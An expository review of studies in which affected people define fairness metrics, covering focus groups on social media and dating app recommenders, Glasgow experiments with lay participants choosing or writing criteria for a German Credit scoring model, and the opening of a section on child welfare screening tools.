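The researchers recruited through open calls on social media and in Slack channels, and paid each person $30. The creators ranged from an animator with fewer than 500 followers to a history educator with more than 10,000. Nine of the thirteen participants were women. Twelve described themselves as white, some alongside another identity. Smith and colleagues warn that the group probably missed kinds of unfairness that other people experience. One creator, for instance, wanted platforms to stop suppressing people who aren't white men, but hardly anyone in the groups could have described racial suppression from their own experience.

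Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, the lead author's dissertation, reproduces the timetable and the shared document for the creators' groups. After ten minutes of arrivals, the participants went through four activities:

1. **Introduction (10 minutes).** They described the platforms they used, how they thought the algorithms worked and whether they had ever tried to "hack" them.
2. **Unfairness (25 minutes).** They wrote down episodes of fair and unfair treatment, then discussed them while the researchers compiled a list of concerns.
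3. **Goals and definitions (15 minutes).** Each group chose a platform that everyone knew, such as Instagram or Hinge. Each person listed fairness goals for it and condensed them into a one-sentence definition.
4. **Metrics (20 minutes).** They spent ten minutes writing metrics and ten discussing them.

For each metric, participants had to specify what data the platform would need to collect, which groups it would need to compare, how anyone would know that it had achieved fairness, and how they would know that it was still not fair enough.

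Asking about failure separately from the fairness threshold could expose a gap in the metric, even though a platform that misses the threshold is by definition not fair enough. The history educator, PC3, wanted to compare creators' exposure by race, culture, language, gender identity and "personal aesthetics". Her sign of failure was that small creators with good content still got very few views. A platform could give every race the same average exposure and still give small accounts little, so her comparison would have missed that failure.

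### PD1's categorical rejection rate

PD1 wanted to meet women, but men kept seeing and liking her profile. She said this wasted her time and theirs, and that it felt like losing an opportunity. Her definition of fairness was that all profiles should have equal visibility among the people by whom the user wants to be seen. Her metric was to "identify how many categorically incompatible profiles are being shown to a user", with particular attention to marginalised users, such as LGBTQ+ people. As a formula, it might be:

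R(u) = categorically incompatible profiles shown to u / all profiles shown to u

PD1 asked only "how many", so dividing by the total goes beyond what PD1 asked for. Without that division, people who use the app more would look worse off.

The formula also points the wrong way. PD1 complained about who saw her profile, but the metric as she worded it concerns the profiles that she sees. Suppose the app shows her 100 women and no men, so that R is zero. It may meanwhile show her profile to 300 people, 120 of them men. A metric for her complaint would be:

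R′(u) = categorically incompatible people who see u's profile / all people who see u's profile

This gives 40%. The two versions agree across the whole platform, since every display has one viewer and one profile. They differ when the platform calculates the rate for one group, as PD1 wanted. The incompatible profiles would appear on the men's screens, and the rate for women seeking women would stay at zero.

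PD1 also didn't specify which differences are categorical. Gender clearly was for her, but other users might rule out smokers, parents or members of another religion. Smith and colleagues report no threshold for her metric.

PD2 did give a threshold for a similar metric, limited to gender and sexuality. He would call the app fair if it showed a profile to at least 50–60% of its "intended target user". This could mean that at least half the people who see a profile should be people its owner wants to reach, in which case up to half could still be the wrong people. It could also mean that at least half of all the people the owner wants to reach should see the profile. A user with 20,000 potential matches would then need at least 10,000 of them to see it, and the app could show it to any number of other people.

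### PC4's five per cent

PC4 posts movement videos to more than 10,000 followers. She said that platforms had treated videos of her "dancing fully clothed" as too sexual and had suppressed her content without explanation, which cost her opportunities. Her goals were consistent exposure and transparency about policies, especially the reasons for taking content down. Her metric covered only exposure. If accounts from different demographic groups had a similar "exposure percentage average (within 5% of each other)", the platform was fair. For a group g with n accounts, where eₐ is the exposure of account a:

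Ē(g) = (1/n) Σₐ eₐ

highest Ē(g) − lowest Ē(g) ≤ 5%

PC4 did not specify what the exposure is a percentage of. If it is the share of all views on the platform, every account's share is close to zero and the platform will always pass. If it is the share of an account's followers who see a post, the metric is more useful, but "within 5%" could mean percentage points or a relative difference. Averages of 12% and 8% are four percentage points apart, which passes under the first reading, but 8 is a third less than 12, which fails under the second.

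An average can also hide neglect within a group. If four accounts in one group each reach 10% of their followers, and four in another reach 1%, 1%, 1% and 37%, both groups average 10%.

Even with these details settled, the metric could miss what happened to PC4. A platform that wrongly suppresses dancers may still give women as a whole as much exposure as men. A form of equal opportunity would fit PC4's case better, requiring that posts that comply with the rules be eligible for recommendation at the same rate in every group. But somebody would have to judge which posts comply, which is what PC4 and the platforms disagreed about.

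The shared document may explain part of the mismatch. It contained a sample "racism metric", under which the platform was fair if no racial group of creators got over 10% more exposure than the others. PC4's metric has the same structure with half the tolerance. The sample goals also included an "equal opportunity" for every creator to reach viewers, and PC4 defined fairness as "equal opportunity for all users". The facilitators allowed participants to look at the example and at one another's answers for inspiration. This is a sensible way to help people write their first metric in ten minutes, but it makes PC4's metric weak evidence that creators would choose demographic comparisons on their own.

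The metric also leaves out quality, although PC1, PC3 and PC5 wanted exposure to depend on it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) shows why this matters by describing an invented platform with three creators. The first gets 200 of every 210 units of exposure, the second gets 10 and the third none, and creators who get less than about a tenth are likely to leave. A guaranteed minimum would keep the second creator on the platform, but it would also force the platform to promote the third, whose content has little value for any user. A quality condition would help only if the platform could measure quality, which Smith and colleagues call an open challenge. Past views are a poor measure because they depend on past exposure.

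### When more exposure is worse

Creators complained mainly of too little exposure. PC5 gained only one or two followers a day and doubted he would ever catch up with established accounts, and PC3 thought Instagram had stopped promoting images once it introduced short videos. Dating app users mostly complained that apps showed them to the wrong people. PD3, who is nonbinary, had excluded men on Hinge but kept getting likes from men, and suspected the app classed PD3 as a woman because of their photos. PD2 received a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. PD5 said such people ignored her or talked down to her, and that the app did not feel safe.

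Smith and colleagues call the second problem over-exposure, but it is more about who the viewers are than how many there are. Five of the seven dating app users also wanted everyone to have an equal chance of being seen by potential dates. They wanted plenty of exposure to the right people and little or none to everyone else.

A metric that treats all exposure as a benefit cannot capture this. Suppose an app shows the average straight woman's profile to 200 men and the average lesbian's profile to 100 women. Lesbians are at a disadvantage under this metric, but the app could close the gap by also showing each lesbian's profile to 100 men. Both groups would then average 200 views and score as equal, even though the app would be doing to every lesbian user what PD1 complained about.

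One way to correct this is to subtract unwanted exposure:

net exposure = wanted views − h × unwanted views

If h is zero, the average lesbian's score stays at 100 despite the 100 men. If h is 0.5, her score falls to 50. But somebody has to choose h, and a single value would have to cover both a wasted swipe and a racist message.

The same problem can affect creators. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which trans creators wanted TikTok to stop showing their videos to transphobic users, who might respond with hate speech. But *The Pin of Shame* (2025), a study of creators who pin inappropriate comments under their own posts, found that participants often believed negative comments made algorithms promote a post. Some exposed themselves to such comments to reach more people, though less experienced creators were more likely to feel overwhelmed and withdraw. The right value of h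 therefore probably differs from person to person, even on one platform.

### Hidden algorithms and arbitrary thresholds

Most participants were unsure how the recommendation systems worked. PD5 found it hard to say whether an app was treating her fairly, and PC1 could say only "what feels unfair". Such impressions can at least suggest what to measure, regardless of how strong they are as evidence about a hidden algorithm. The platform then has to measure it, because users see too little. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommending With, Not For* that even many recommendations to one user are not enough to judge whether providers have equal opportunities.

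Participants also struggled to say how much inequality was too much. One participant, PD1, asked what "arbitrary numbers" they were choosing to mark success or failure. The table lists some other metrics, with a dash where Smith and colleagues report no threshold.

| Participant | What to measure | When the platform is fair |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Exposure of content posted by small and large accounts | – |
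| PC2 | Share of a user's feed that comes from small accounts | – |
| PD4 | How much of its sorting and matching the app explains to users | When it explains everything |
| PD5 | Whether profiles with more likes or conventional good looks get priority | – |
| PD7 | Diversity of the profiles shown, within the user's stated preferences | At least 50% diversity for every user |

A number is not much help without a formula for calculating it. Suppose PD7's diversity means the chance that two profiles drawn at random from a long list differ in some feature. If the feature has only two values, that chance can't exceed about 50%, so her threshold would require an almost perfectly even split. If it has ten values, the maximum is about 90% and the threshold is fairly lenient.

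### An illustrator, an AI artist and the price of diversity

Smith and colleagues found a conflict over AI-generated art between two providers in the second group. PC6, an illustrator, wanted social media to ban it. She said it used stolen work by people she knew, that those artists were getting fewer and fewer views, and that they could not opt out. PC5, who makes art with AI, thought banning or suppressing it would be unfair to him.

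An exposure metric cannot settle this, because someone must first decide whether AI artists are a group with a claim to equal exposure. PC5 had proposed that algorithms should ignore anything unrelated to the content, but PC5 and PC6 could disagree about whether the use of AI is part of the content. Part of PC6's complaint is about consent rather than exposure. Letting artists refuse to have their work used by AI companies would address that part without hiding PC5's pictures, but it would not address the objection about lost views.

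Dating app users' goals of diversity and safety conflicted, sometimes within one person's proposals. PD5 wanted apps to show people a "utopian" variety of others, but admitted that this assumes everyone is kind and respectful. PD7 also asked for variety, but warned that apps sometimes match trans people with transphobic users who then abuse them. PD4 wondered whether dating was inherently unfair and whether people really wanted apps to make it otherwise.

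PD7's metric is meant to reconcile the two aims by requiring diversity only within a user's stated preferences. This would have helped PD1, whose preference was about gender. It would do less for a trans woman who wants to meet men. A gender setting does not exclude transphobic men, so she could receive abuse every day even if her categorical rejection rate were zero.

### How a fairness target can fail

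PD1 feared that developers would treat a metric as the final step and "stop caring" about experiences that it didn't capture. PD3 worried that a platform could make a small group feel so unwelcome that its members left, and then meet the target because "there's no one there".

Smith and colleagues connect these fears to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. PD3's scenario is an example. Suppose an app has 100 trans users. For 60 of them, 50% of the people who see their profiles are incompatible, and for the other 40, 10% are. The group's average is 34%, compared with 10% for everyone else. If the 60 leave in frustration, the average for trans users falls to 10% and the gap disappears, although the app has not improved for anyone. A platform could guard against this by tracking everyone who joined in a given month and reporting how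 many had left.

PD1 has a slightly different fear, that managers might use her metric as an excuse to ignore harassment even if it remained perfectly accurate about incompatible profiles. Better measurement alone will not prevent that. The platform would also have to keep asking users what the metric doesn't capture, which takes more work than updating a dashboard.

### Preferences that exclude other people

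Smith and colleagues have a reservation about their own method because what users want may conflict with wider fairness aims. They cite an argument that dating apps may sometimes have a duty to disobey stated preferences, because these can reflect and amplify discrimination. Under PD1's metric, if a user rules out Black people and the app counts race as categorical, every Black profile it shows that user raises the rejection rate, so an app that drove the rate to zero would enforce racial exclusion.

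The participants did not ask for this. PD1 also wanted apps not to exclude marginalised people, and PD2 wanted no racism or casteism. His restriction to gender and sexuality would remove much of the conflict, since an app could apply those settings without offering one for race. Religion is a harder case because PD6 defended Minder, an app used by many Muslim women she knew, as a harmless way for people to meet the partners they want.

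The reservation is convincing where following one user's wishes would harm other users. But Smith and colleagues put it more broadly, saying that preferences may be incompatible with "the constraints or underlying goals of the system", which could include revenue. A company should need a better reason than revenue to overrule people who say its product exposes them to abuse.

### Asking for transparency

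Participants in both domains asked for transparency. Creators wanted to know what makes a post succeed and why platforms remove content. Dating app users wanted to know why an app showed their profile to certain people. Smith and colleagues argue that transparency lets people check that a system behaves as they expect, but is not itself a claim about how the system distributes benefits.

They are right that comparing groups is not enough here. A platform could report, for each group, the share of removed posts for which it gave a specific reason. If it gave no one a reason, the rates would be equal at 0%, which would not help PC4. A transparency metric therefore needs to include a minimum that everyone receives as well as a comparison between groups.

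Transparency may still be part of fairness. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, treat it as part of procedural fairness, which they call procedural justice. Robin Burke co-authored both this paper and the focus group study. On this view, PC4's complaints about lost exposure and the missing explanation were both about fairness, but her metric covered only lost exposure.

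Smith and colleagues reply that designers can learn from such demands whether or not they fit a theory of fairness, because fairness is not the only desirable property of a recommender system. That is a good reason to record the demands, but PD3 warned that more insight into how an app works would make it seem fairer "even if it isn't". A platform that explained why it showed PD3 to men but kept doing so might get better survey results without solving the problem.

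### Later uses of the method

The 2026 study by Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues is the closest successor. In workshops at the microlender Kiva, they also asked participants how to measure fairness, including what would indicate a high level, a middling level and outright failure. But the participants were employees, not the borrowers whose loans the system recommends. Luo and colleagues built a software prototype that lets people affected by a decision combine existing metrics or create new ones and see the results immediately. Such software can compute only a complete formula, so somebody has to settle details that PC4 and PD1 could leave open in a shared document.

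Ekstrand and colleagues report criticism of co-design projects that consist of a single workshop or focus group in which users only react to designers' ideas. The provider groups also met only once, but they wrote the goals and metrics themselves. They had no say over what a platform did next. Smith writes in her dissertation that she has not yet put the approach into practice, and expects that doing so would bring new challenges.

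## Credit scoring: choosing ready-made metrics or writing new ones

Researchers at the University of Glasgow ran two studies in which people chose fairness criteria for a working credit scoring model. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues offered 18 people eight ready-made metrics, then had them negotiate a common choice in teams. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo and colleagues had 18 people write their own criteria. None of the participants had a background in AI.

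### The bank data behind both studies

Both studies used German Credit, a popular dataset of 1,000 loan applicants at a bank in southern Germany. Each record has 20 features, including savings, job, age and gender, and a label of good or bad credit. In both, the researchers trained a logistic regression model, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability of good credit. Both models predicted the right label for 76% of test applicants.

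According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's datasets, the data's codes for foreign workers are reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. A participant who wanted to protect foreign workers was therefore probably checking how the model treated Germans. The smaller group would contain only about ten of the 200 test applicants, so one decision could change its approval rate by about ten percentage points.

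### First choices from a menu of eight

Each participant in *EARN Fairness* first spent an hour alone with a researcher, using a new program that explained each metric in words and bar charts and showed which applicants counted towards it. The program's design drew partly on earlier tools, including an interface for child welfare. Participants could also change an applicant's label or predicted rating and see how this affected the metrics. They then ranked their three favourite metrics and said whether the group metrics should compare whole groups, such as women and men, or subgroups, such as young women and older men.

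| Metric | First choices |
|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 |
| Consistency | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 |
| Equalized odds | 1 |
| Demographic parity, predictive equality, outcome test | 0 |

The choices add up to 20 because two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency tied for first. By category, nine people put individual fairness first, seven subgroup fairness and two group fairness. Demographic parity is the most widely used metric in fairness research, but only two people listed it, both in third place. Five objected that it ignores individual qualifications.

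Fifteen of the 18 had conditional statistical parity, a group metric, in their top three, so these totals don't necessarily show that people prefer individual fairness to group fairness. Those who chose it gave much the same reasons as others gave for the individual metrics. They wanted the bank to compare people who were alike in ways that matter for a loan. P6 said that mixing people with different types of job would introduce "another discrimination". P14 chose consistency because people similar to her should get the same result. The Danish interviewees, who put qualifications before everything else, had much the same idea.

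P17 pointed out that credit history and employment depend partly on age, so comparing only people with the same credit history is unfair to the young. Five people had a related worry about consistency, because somebody has to decide who counts as similar.

### How much unfairness people would accept

On average, participants would accept a gap of up to 9.28 percentage points between groups and 13.00 points between subgroups. For the individual metrics, where 100% is perfect, they wanted an average score of at least 92.44%. But participants disagreed widely. Their group thresholds ranged from 0 to 30 points, and even three people who ranked the same three metrics in the same order set different thresholds.

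Four people said they allowed more leeway for subgroups because these take more factors into account. There is a good statistical reason to allow it, since the largest gap between subgroups can never be smaller than the gap between the groups they make up, and is usually larger. The ten people who set the same threshold for both were therefore applying a stricter standard to subgroups, whether or not they meant to.

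Luo and colleagues describe the thresholds as relatively strict compared with the law, meaning the 0.8 rule. Whether they are stricter depends on the share of applicants approved, because the 0.8 rule limits the ratio between the two groups' approval rates, while the participants limited the difference. If a bank approves 70% of older applicants, the rule lets it approve as few as 56% of younger ones, a gap of 14 points, so the participants' average threshold is stricter. If the bank approves 20% of older applicants, the rule allows a gap of four points, and the participants' average is more than twice as large.

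The program may also have influenced the thresholds participants chose. They set each threshold with a slider, and as they moved it, the metrics turned green or red to show whether the model passed. Someone who felt that the model was roughly fair could have moved the slider until the metrics turned green.

### Why three teams ended with a combination

For the team sessions, Luo and colleagues split up people with similar preferences so that every team had something to negotiate. They told the teams that all members had to approve the result, and had a voting method ready in case of deadlock.

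The first team relied on majority votes. It chose subgroups over whole groups, dropped the three least popular metrics, and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. P7 objected that group metrics could lead a bank to prefer one of two people with the same income because of that person's group. P8 thought only a selfish person would choose individual fairness. The team eventually agreed to check conditional statistical parity first and to use counterfactual fairness when a rejected applicant complained.

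In the second team, everyone presented their three favourite metrics and nobody changed their mind. A vote on a joint top three failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. P17 then suggested grouping people by conditional statistical parity and applying individual fairness within the groups. Most of the team wanted to use counterfactual fairness for individual fairness, but P15 wanted consistency too, so they included both.

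P10 and P18 dominated the third team's debate. P10 argued for removing the influence of age, gender and foreign worker status first, and only then considering employment and other qualifications. The team accepted this order, putting counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second. Three members had supported counterfactual fairness and two had supported conditional statistical parity. The sixth member, P3, missed the session but had ranked conditional statistical parity first, so full attendance might have produced another tie.

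Luo and colleagues see the combinations as more comprehensive and inclusive definitions of fairness. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the exercise encouraged teams to add metrics. Every member had a veto, and the teams could add a metric without having to retrain the model, turn down any applicants or explain what a bank should do when the metrics conflict. Under those conditions, the easiest way to get six people to agree is to include everyone's favourite. A lender would have to give something up to satisfy each extra metric, and the teams might have included fewer if they had faced the same trade-offs.

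The combinations also don't specify what "first" means. If a model has to pass both metrics, the order makes no difference. If counterfactual fairness applies only to complaints, as in the first team's combination, it works as a right of appeal. But that appeal would succeed only for people whose result changes with their age, gender or foreign worker status, so it would not help someone rejected because of a mistake in their credit history.

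### What a choice from a menu leaves out

People can choose the same metric for different reasons. P12 liked consistency partly because comparing herself with others would help her understand "why I cannot achieve better results". She wanted an explanation, but a model can score 100% on consistency without providing one. P16 took the bank's point of view and called fairness among applicants with bad credit "meaningless", because the purpose was to serve good customers. Yet her third choice was equalized odds, which includes those applicants, because she reasoned that the bank needs a strategy for every kind of customer. A tally of metrics would record both participants' choices as the preferences of people subject to credit decisions.

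The menu in *EARN Fairness* also limited participants to checking for unfairness by age, gender and foreign worker status. They could use job, savings, employment and credit history only as legitimate features, meaning acceptable reasons for different results. Someone who believed that banks treat unskilled workers unfairly could not express that with any of the eight metrics.

A third Glasgow study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), removed this restriction. It let people apply a metric to any of the 20 features and describe custom metrics. The 26 people in the analysis picked about six features each. Fifteen of them wanted to check whether the model discriminated between applicants with and without a registered telephone, a feature that one participant called "nonsense" as credit data. They chose a metric for a feature 128 times in total, and 28 of those choices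 were custom metrics, mostly combinations of existing ones. Again, nobody chose demographic parity.

Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but left four out of the analysis because those four judged fairness by which features the model should use rather than by its results. This made sense in a study of outcomes, but when Luo and colleagues later let people write their own criteria, rules about features were the most common type.

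### How people arrived at criteria of their own

The sessions for writing criteria took about 95 minutes. The researchers showed each participant sample applicants, explained the 20 features and the model's weights, and said which features the law protects. They then asked what fairness meant to the participant, or how the participant would check whether the model was fair. They explained the eight metrics only after that, using printed cards.

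Luo and colleagues identify four actions through which people formed their ideas, though not everyone took all four and many went back and forth:

1. **Exploring the features.** Fifteen people went through the list to see what the model knew about applicants.
2. **Taking a standpoint.** Thirteen people imagined what might happen to others, for example because of historical bias against women. Five thought about their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who said a lender had once rejected them for that reason.
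3. **Picking out features.** Everyone chose features to watch. Nine people wanted to keep some of them out of the model altogether, and eight would allow them in with little or no weight.
4. **Dividing up the values.** Thirteen people decided which values of a feature needed protection. P7, for instance, protected people over 65 as well as those under 25, although fairness studies of credit usually protect only the young.

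Participants then turned their ideas into criteria with a prototype that had four modules. The first applied an existing metric to any feature. The second combined metrics with "and" or "or", by order of priority, or by weight. The third let people build a new outcome metric from drop-down menus by choosing a probability and the applicants it should cover. The fourth let them set procedural rules, such as requiring that gender have no weight or that savings matter more than age.

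Participants set a threshold for every criterion, mostly between 0% and 20%. Thirteen people also set priorities among their criteria. Eight of them required a certain number of criteria to pass, including two who required all of them to pass. Requiring two out of three is risky if one criterion, such as gender, matters most, because a model could fail that criterion and still count as fair.

### Forty-seven criteria

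The 18 participants wrote 47 criteria, between one and five each.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| Procedural rule | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, 13 concerned features that the law does not protect. P8 applied equal opportunity to jobs. In the notation of the eight metrics, where Ŷ = 1 is a prediction of good credit and Y = 1 a label of good credit, her criterion was:

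P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, job = unskilled) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, job = any other)

P8 wanted unskilled workers with good credit to be as likely as everyone else with good credit to get a good rating. This is the standard formula for equal opportunity, but she used it to protect people based on their job, and *EARN Fairness* had allowed job only as a legitimate reason for different results. An expert who knew only that she chose equal opportunity would have missed this new use.

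P7 wrote a new outcome metric by narrowing predictive equality to shorter loans:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration 0–24 months, foreign worker = yes) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration 0–24 months, foreign worker = no)

One fairness criterion requires that, among applicants with bad credit who want a short loan, foreign workers be as likely as others to get a good rating by mistake. Luo and colleagues describe the criterion as covering loans of up to one year, but their formula covers loans of up to two years, which changes the set of applicants it applies to. The criterion ignores longer loans, so a model could treat foreign workers badly on every three-year loan and still pass.

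Three of the six new outcome metrics used the false negative rate, the share of applicants with good credit whom the model wrongly rates as bad. The cards did not include this rate, so the participants worked it out themselves. However, P15's version measures errors among all applicants without comparing groups. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 10 of 200 applicants with good credit, a rate of 5%. If all ten belong to a group of 20 immigrants, the model has rejected half the group, but the overall rate doesn't show this.

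### Rules about features

Ten of the 18 procedural rules barred the model from using certain features. P11, for example, ruled out the features for gender, foreign worker status and telephone. One advantage of such rules is that they do not depend on the labels. P2 ranked his procedural rule above one about accuracy because the bank tellers whose judgements the model should match might have been biased.

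But leaving a feature out can make a model less fair. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. An insurer that also considers race can work out how well a red car predicts aggressive driving. A rule like P11's would allow the first method but not the second.

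The other eight rules were more complicated. P16 wrote:

1{ ω(credit history) ≠ 0 ∧ ω(savings) ≠ 0 ∧ ω(gender) = 0 ∧ ω(age) = 0 ∧ ω(credit history) > ω(f) for every other feature f }

Here ω is a feature's weight in the model, ∧ means "and", and the expression equals 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. P16 wanted the model to rely most on credit history, to use savings as well, and to give no weight to gender or age.

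The formula does not quite require this. A weight of 0.0001 on savings would satisfy the second condition, though savings would then hardly matter. The last condition compares signed weights, so a model with a weight of 1 on credit history and −3 on loan duration passes, even though duration affects the result three times as strongly if both features are on the same scale. Weights also depend on units. Measuring a loan in thousands of marks instead of single marks makes its weight a thousand times larger without changing any prediction. Comparing absolute weights on a common scale would be closer to what P16 meant.

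The prototype also scored procedural rules more leniently than the formula suggests. It reported the share of rules the model followed. If each of P16's conditions counts as a rule, a model that broke only the one about gender would score 80%, and the prototype would classify it as fair for anyone who tolerated a deviation of 25%.

### P6's two conditions on gender

All eight combined criteria used "and". One of them came from P6, who required both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender. (The numbering starts again in each study, so she is not the P6 of *EARN Fairness*.) Changing an applicant's gender should never change the prediction, and men and women should be equally likely to get a good rating:

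(1/N) Σ 1{ p(X, female) = p(X, male) } = 1 ∧ P(Ŷ = 1 | female) = P(Ŷ = 1 | male)

She wanted to put the threshold "down at zero", though she doubted that any real model would achieve this.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women earn enough for a loan. The model meets a fairness definition that requires the same decision when only an applicant's gender changes. It does not meet one that requires equal approval rates, because the rate for men is 20 percentage points higher.

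The lender could equalize the rates by raising the cutoff for men and lowering it for women until 50 of each qualify. But the first condition would then fail, because at least ten of the rejected men would have got the loan with the women's cutoff, and at least ten of the accepted women would have been refused with the men's. The score for counterfactual fairness would therefore be 90% at most.

The lender could satisfy P6's criterion by approving everybody or nobody, or by finding features that predict repayment and are equally common among men and women. But the criterion rules out most ordinary uses of income wherever men earn more. P6 may have wanted that, or she may have thought both conditions meant that gender should not matter, in which case an example with incomes might have changed her mind.

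### Flipping an attribute and imagining a different life

The Glasgow studies calculated counterfactual fairness by changing one entry in an applicant's record. The definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed is much more demanding:

P(Ŷ[A ← a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A ← a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A and X are again the protected attribute and the rest of the record, a and a′ are the actual and alternative values of A, and U stands for background factors that nothing in the record causes. To apply the definition, an analyst infers U from the person's record, changes the attribute, recalculates everything it affects, and looks at the new prediction.

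Suppose employers pay women €4,000 a year less than men with the same background, and a lender requires an income of €30,000. A woman who earns €28,000 does not get a loan. If we change only the gender in her record, her income stays at €28,000 and the model still rejects her, so the model passes the test. The causal definition also takes into account that she would have earned €32,000 as a man. She would then have got the loan, so the model is unfair to her under this definition.

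The simple test can also fail a model that the causal definition would pass. Suppose another lender approves anyone who earns more than the average for their own gender, which is €32,000 for women and €36,000 for men. A woman with €33,000 gets a loan. If we change only her gender, she becomes a man with a below-average income, and the model rejects her. But if she had been a man all along, she would have earned €37,000 and still got the loan.

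With the causal definition, P6's second condition can become redundant. If a model uses only background factors that are independent of gender, men and women automatically get good ratings at the same rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives a similar result for university admissions, assuming no confounding (hidden common causes that distort the comparison). Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) went further in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* and argued that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

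Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, showed that this goes too far. Silva, who helped create the causal definition, accepts that it implies demographic parity in the special case, but not in general. Even in the special case, demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. The lender who compares people with the average for their gender can achieve equal approval rates, but is counterfactually fair only if a woman who earns more than the average woman would, as a man, have earned more than the average man. No data can show this, because nobody's income is observed both as a woman and as a man.

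The flipping test avoids such untestable assumptions, which makes it practical for a session with lay people. Three participants in *EARN Fairness* preferred it to consistency because they considered it more objective. But P2 found its main weakness without knowing the causal definition. She noticed that changing an applicant's attributes hardly affected the predictions, although she could see a difference between age groups, and concluded that the metric was "not that helpful".

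### What the researchers still supplied

People who wrote their own criteria had much more freedom than those who chose from a menu, but they still worked with the researchers' materials. Luo and colleagues count 32 of the 47 criteria as self-defined, but eight of these combine metrics from the cards. With the 15 that were not self-defined, that makes 23 criteria, almost half, that consist entirely of metrics the researchers had just explained. The researchers introduced the metrics as examples and, based on pilot sessions, believed that the cards did not influence people. A group that never saw the cards would have been a better test.

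The feature list probably had an even stronger influence. Every procedural rule that Luo and colleagues describe concerns the use of features. No participant's criterion required the bank to give reasons, let applicants correct mistakes or have a person read the application. The session began with a list of features, and almost everything in the procedural module concerned how the model used them, so participants had little to prompt such ideas and no easy way to express them. It is also possible that these requirements did not matter to them.

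The researchers also helped write the criteria. When the prototype could not express an idea, participants explained or sketched it, and a researcher turned it into a formula for them to confirm. The prototype had no way to exclude features from training or to measure overall accuracy. These gaps affected the ten rules about excluded features and the three criteria based on the false negative rate, which together made up more than a quarter of the total. Participants could therefore go beyond what the software allowed, but they needed the researchers' help to do so. When the data contained nobody from a subgroup that a participant had defined, the researchers generated artificial applicants, so some results may partly reflect artificial data.

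After the session, participants scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts. Lay people can evidently learn the basics in an hour and a half with an expert beside them. The score does not show that they could predict how their own criteria would affect applicants, which is harder.

Participants reported a low workload, averaging 7.00 out of 21, but this average includes physical demand, which was slight because the task was done at a computer. Mental demand averaged 11.89 and effort 10.61. P12 rated her effort at the maximum of 21, yet her overall score was only 8.17. In *EARN Fairness*, eight of the 18 participants found the program mentally challenging. P3 could follow the calculations but did not "know what the point is".

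Neither study involved real loan decisions. In the study of self-written criteria, the researchers deliberately gave participants no credit rating of their own, because people tend to think a system is fairer when it favours them. This removed one source of bias, but it also meant that no participant could speak from the experience of being turned down by this model. Most participants were graduates (17 of the 18 in *EARN Fairness* and 14 of the 18 who wrote their own criteria). No lender had to act on the results, so participants never found out how many loans a threshold of zero would eliminate, or who would lose them.

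## Child welfare and welfare fraud: when people object to the system itself

The credit studies let people write almost any rule for a bank's model, but assumed that the bank would use a model. Public agencies cannot assume that the families and benefit recipients they screen accept being scored. A high score may send an investigator to someone's home, and some of the people who face that risk want the agency to stop scoring them, even if its error rates are equal across groups.

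### Three views of a child abuse model

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records on child welfare, crime and public assistance. Screeners can overrule the score. An investigation may lead to services for the family or to the removal of the child.

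*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) combined interviews with a program that let people inspect a model of this kind through three views. The study used synthetic cases based on the county's data and reduced the score to "high risk" or "low risk".

The case-by-case view put two children's cases next to each other, with or without the model's predictions. The group view showed a bar chart of error rates and other measures for any groups the user picked. The similarity view placed one case at the left of a plot and all the others to its right, with the least similar furthest away. Users decided what counted as similar by setting a weight w for each feature in the formula:

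d(p, q) = √( Σᵢ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the values of feature i in the two cases. If a user gives the child's gender a weight of zero, two cases that differ only in gender are at distance zero, and the user can check whether the model treats them alike. This view therefore let participants define similarity themselves.

Each video session took about 90 minutes, and participants thought aloud throughout. They began with 14 fixed pairs of cases without predictions and said which child, if either, the model should prioritize. They then compared random pairs with predictions, set their own similarity weights, and finally explored the group view. The researchers had planned to discuss group criteria at the end, but moved those questions to the start to save time. Participants therefore judged the criteria from explanatory diagrams, before seeing the model's error rates for any group.

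### Who answered, and what they supported

Eight of the 12 participants were social workers and four were parents. The social workers were all enrolled in social work programmes, and five had practical experience. The researchers recruited the parents through parent groups and their own social media. For ethical reasons, they did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system.

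The interviewers asked about demographic parity, equalized odds, and unawareness, which means leaving an attribute out of the model. Participants considered each of these three criteria for five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the gender of the alleged perpetrator.

| Criterion | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 66.7% |
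| Demographic parity | 43.3% |
| Unawareness | 41.7% |

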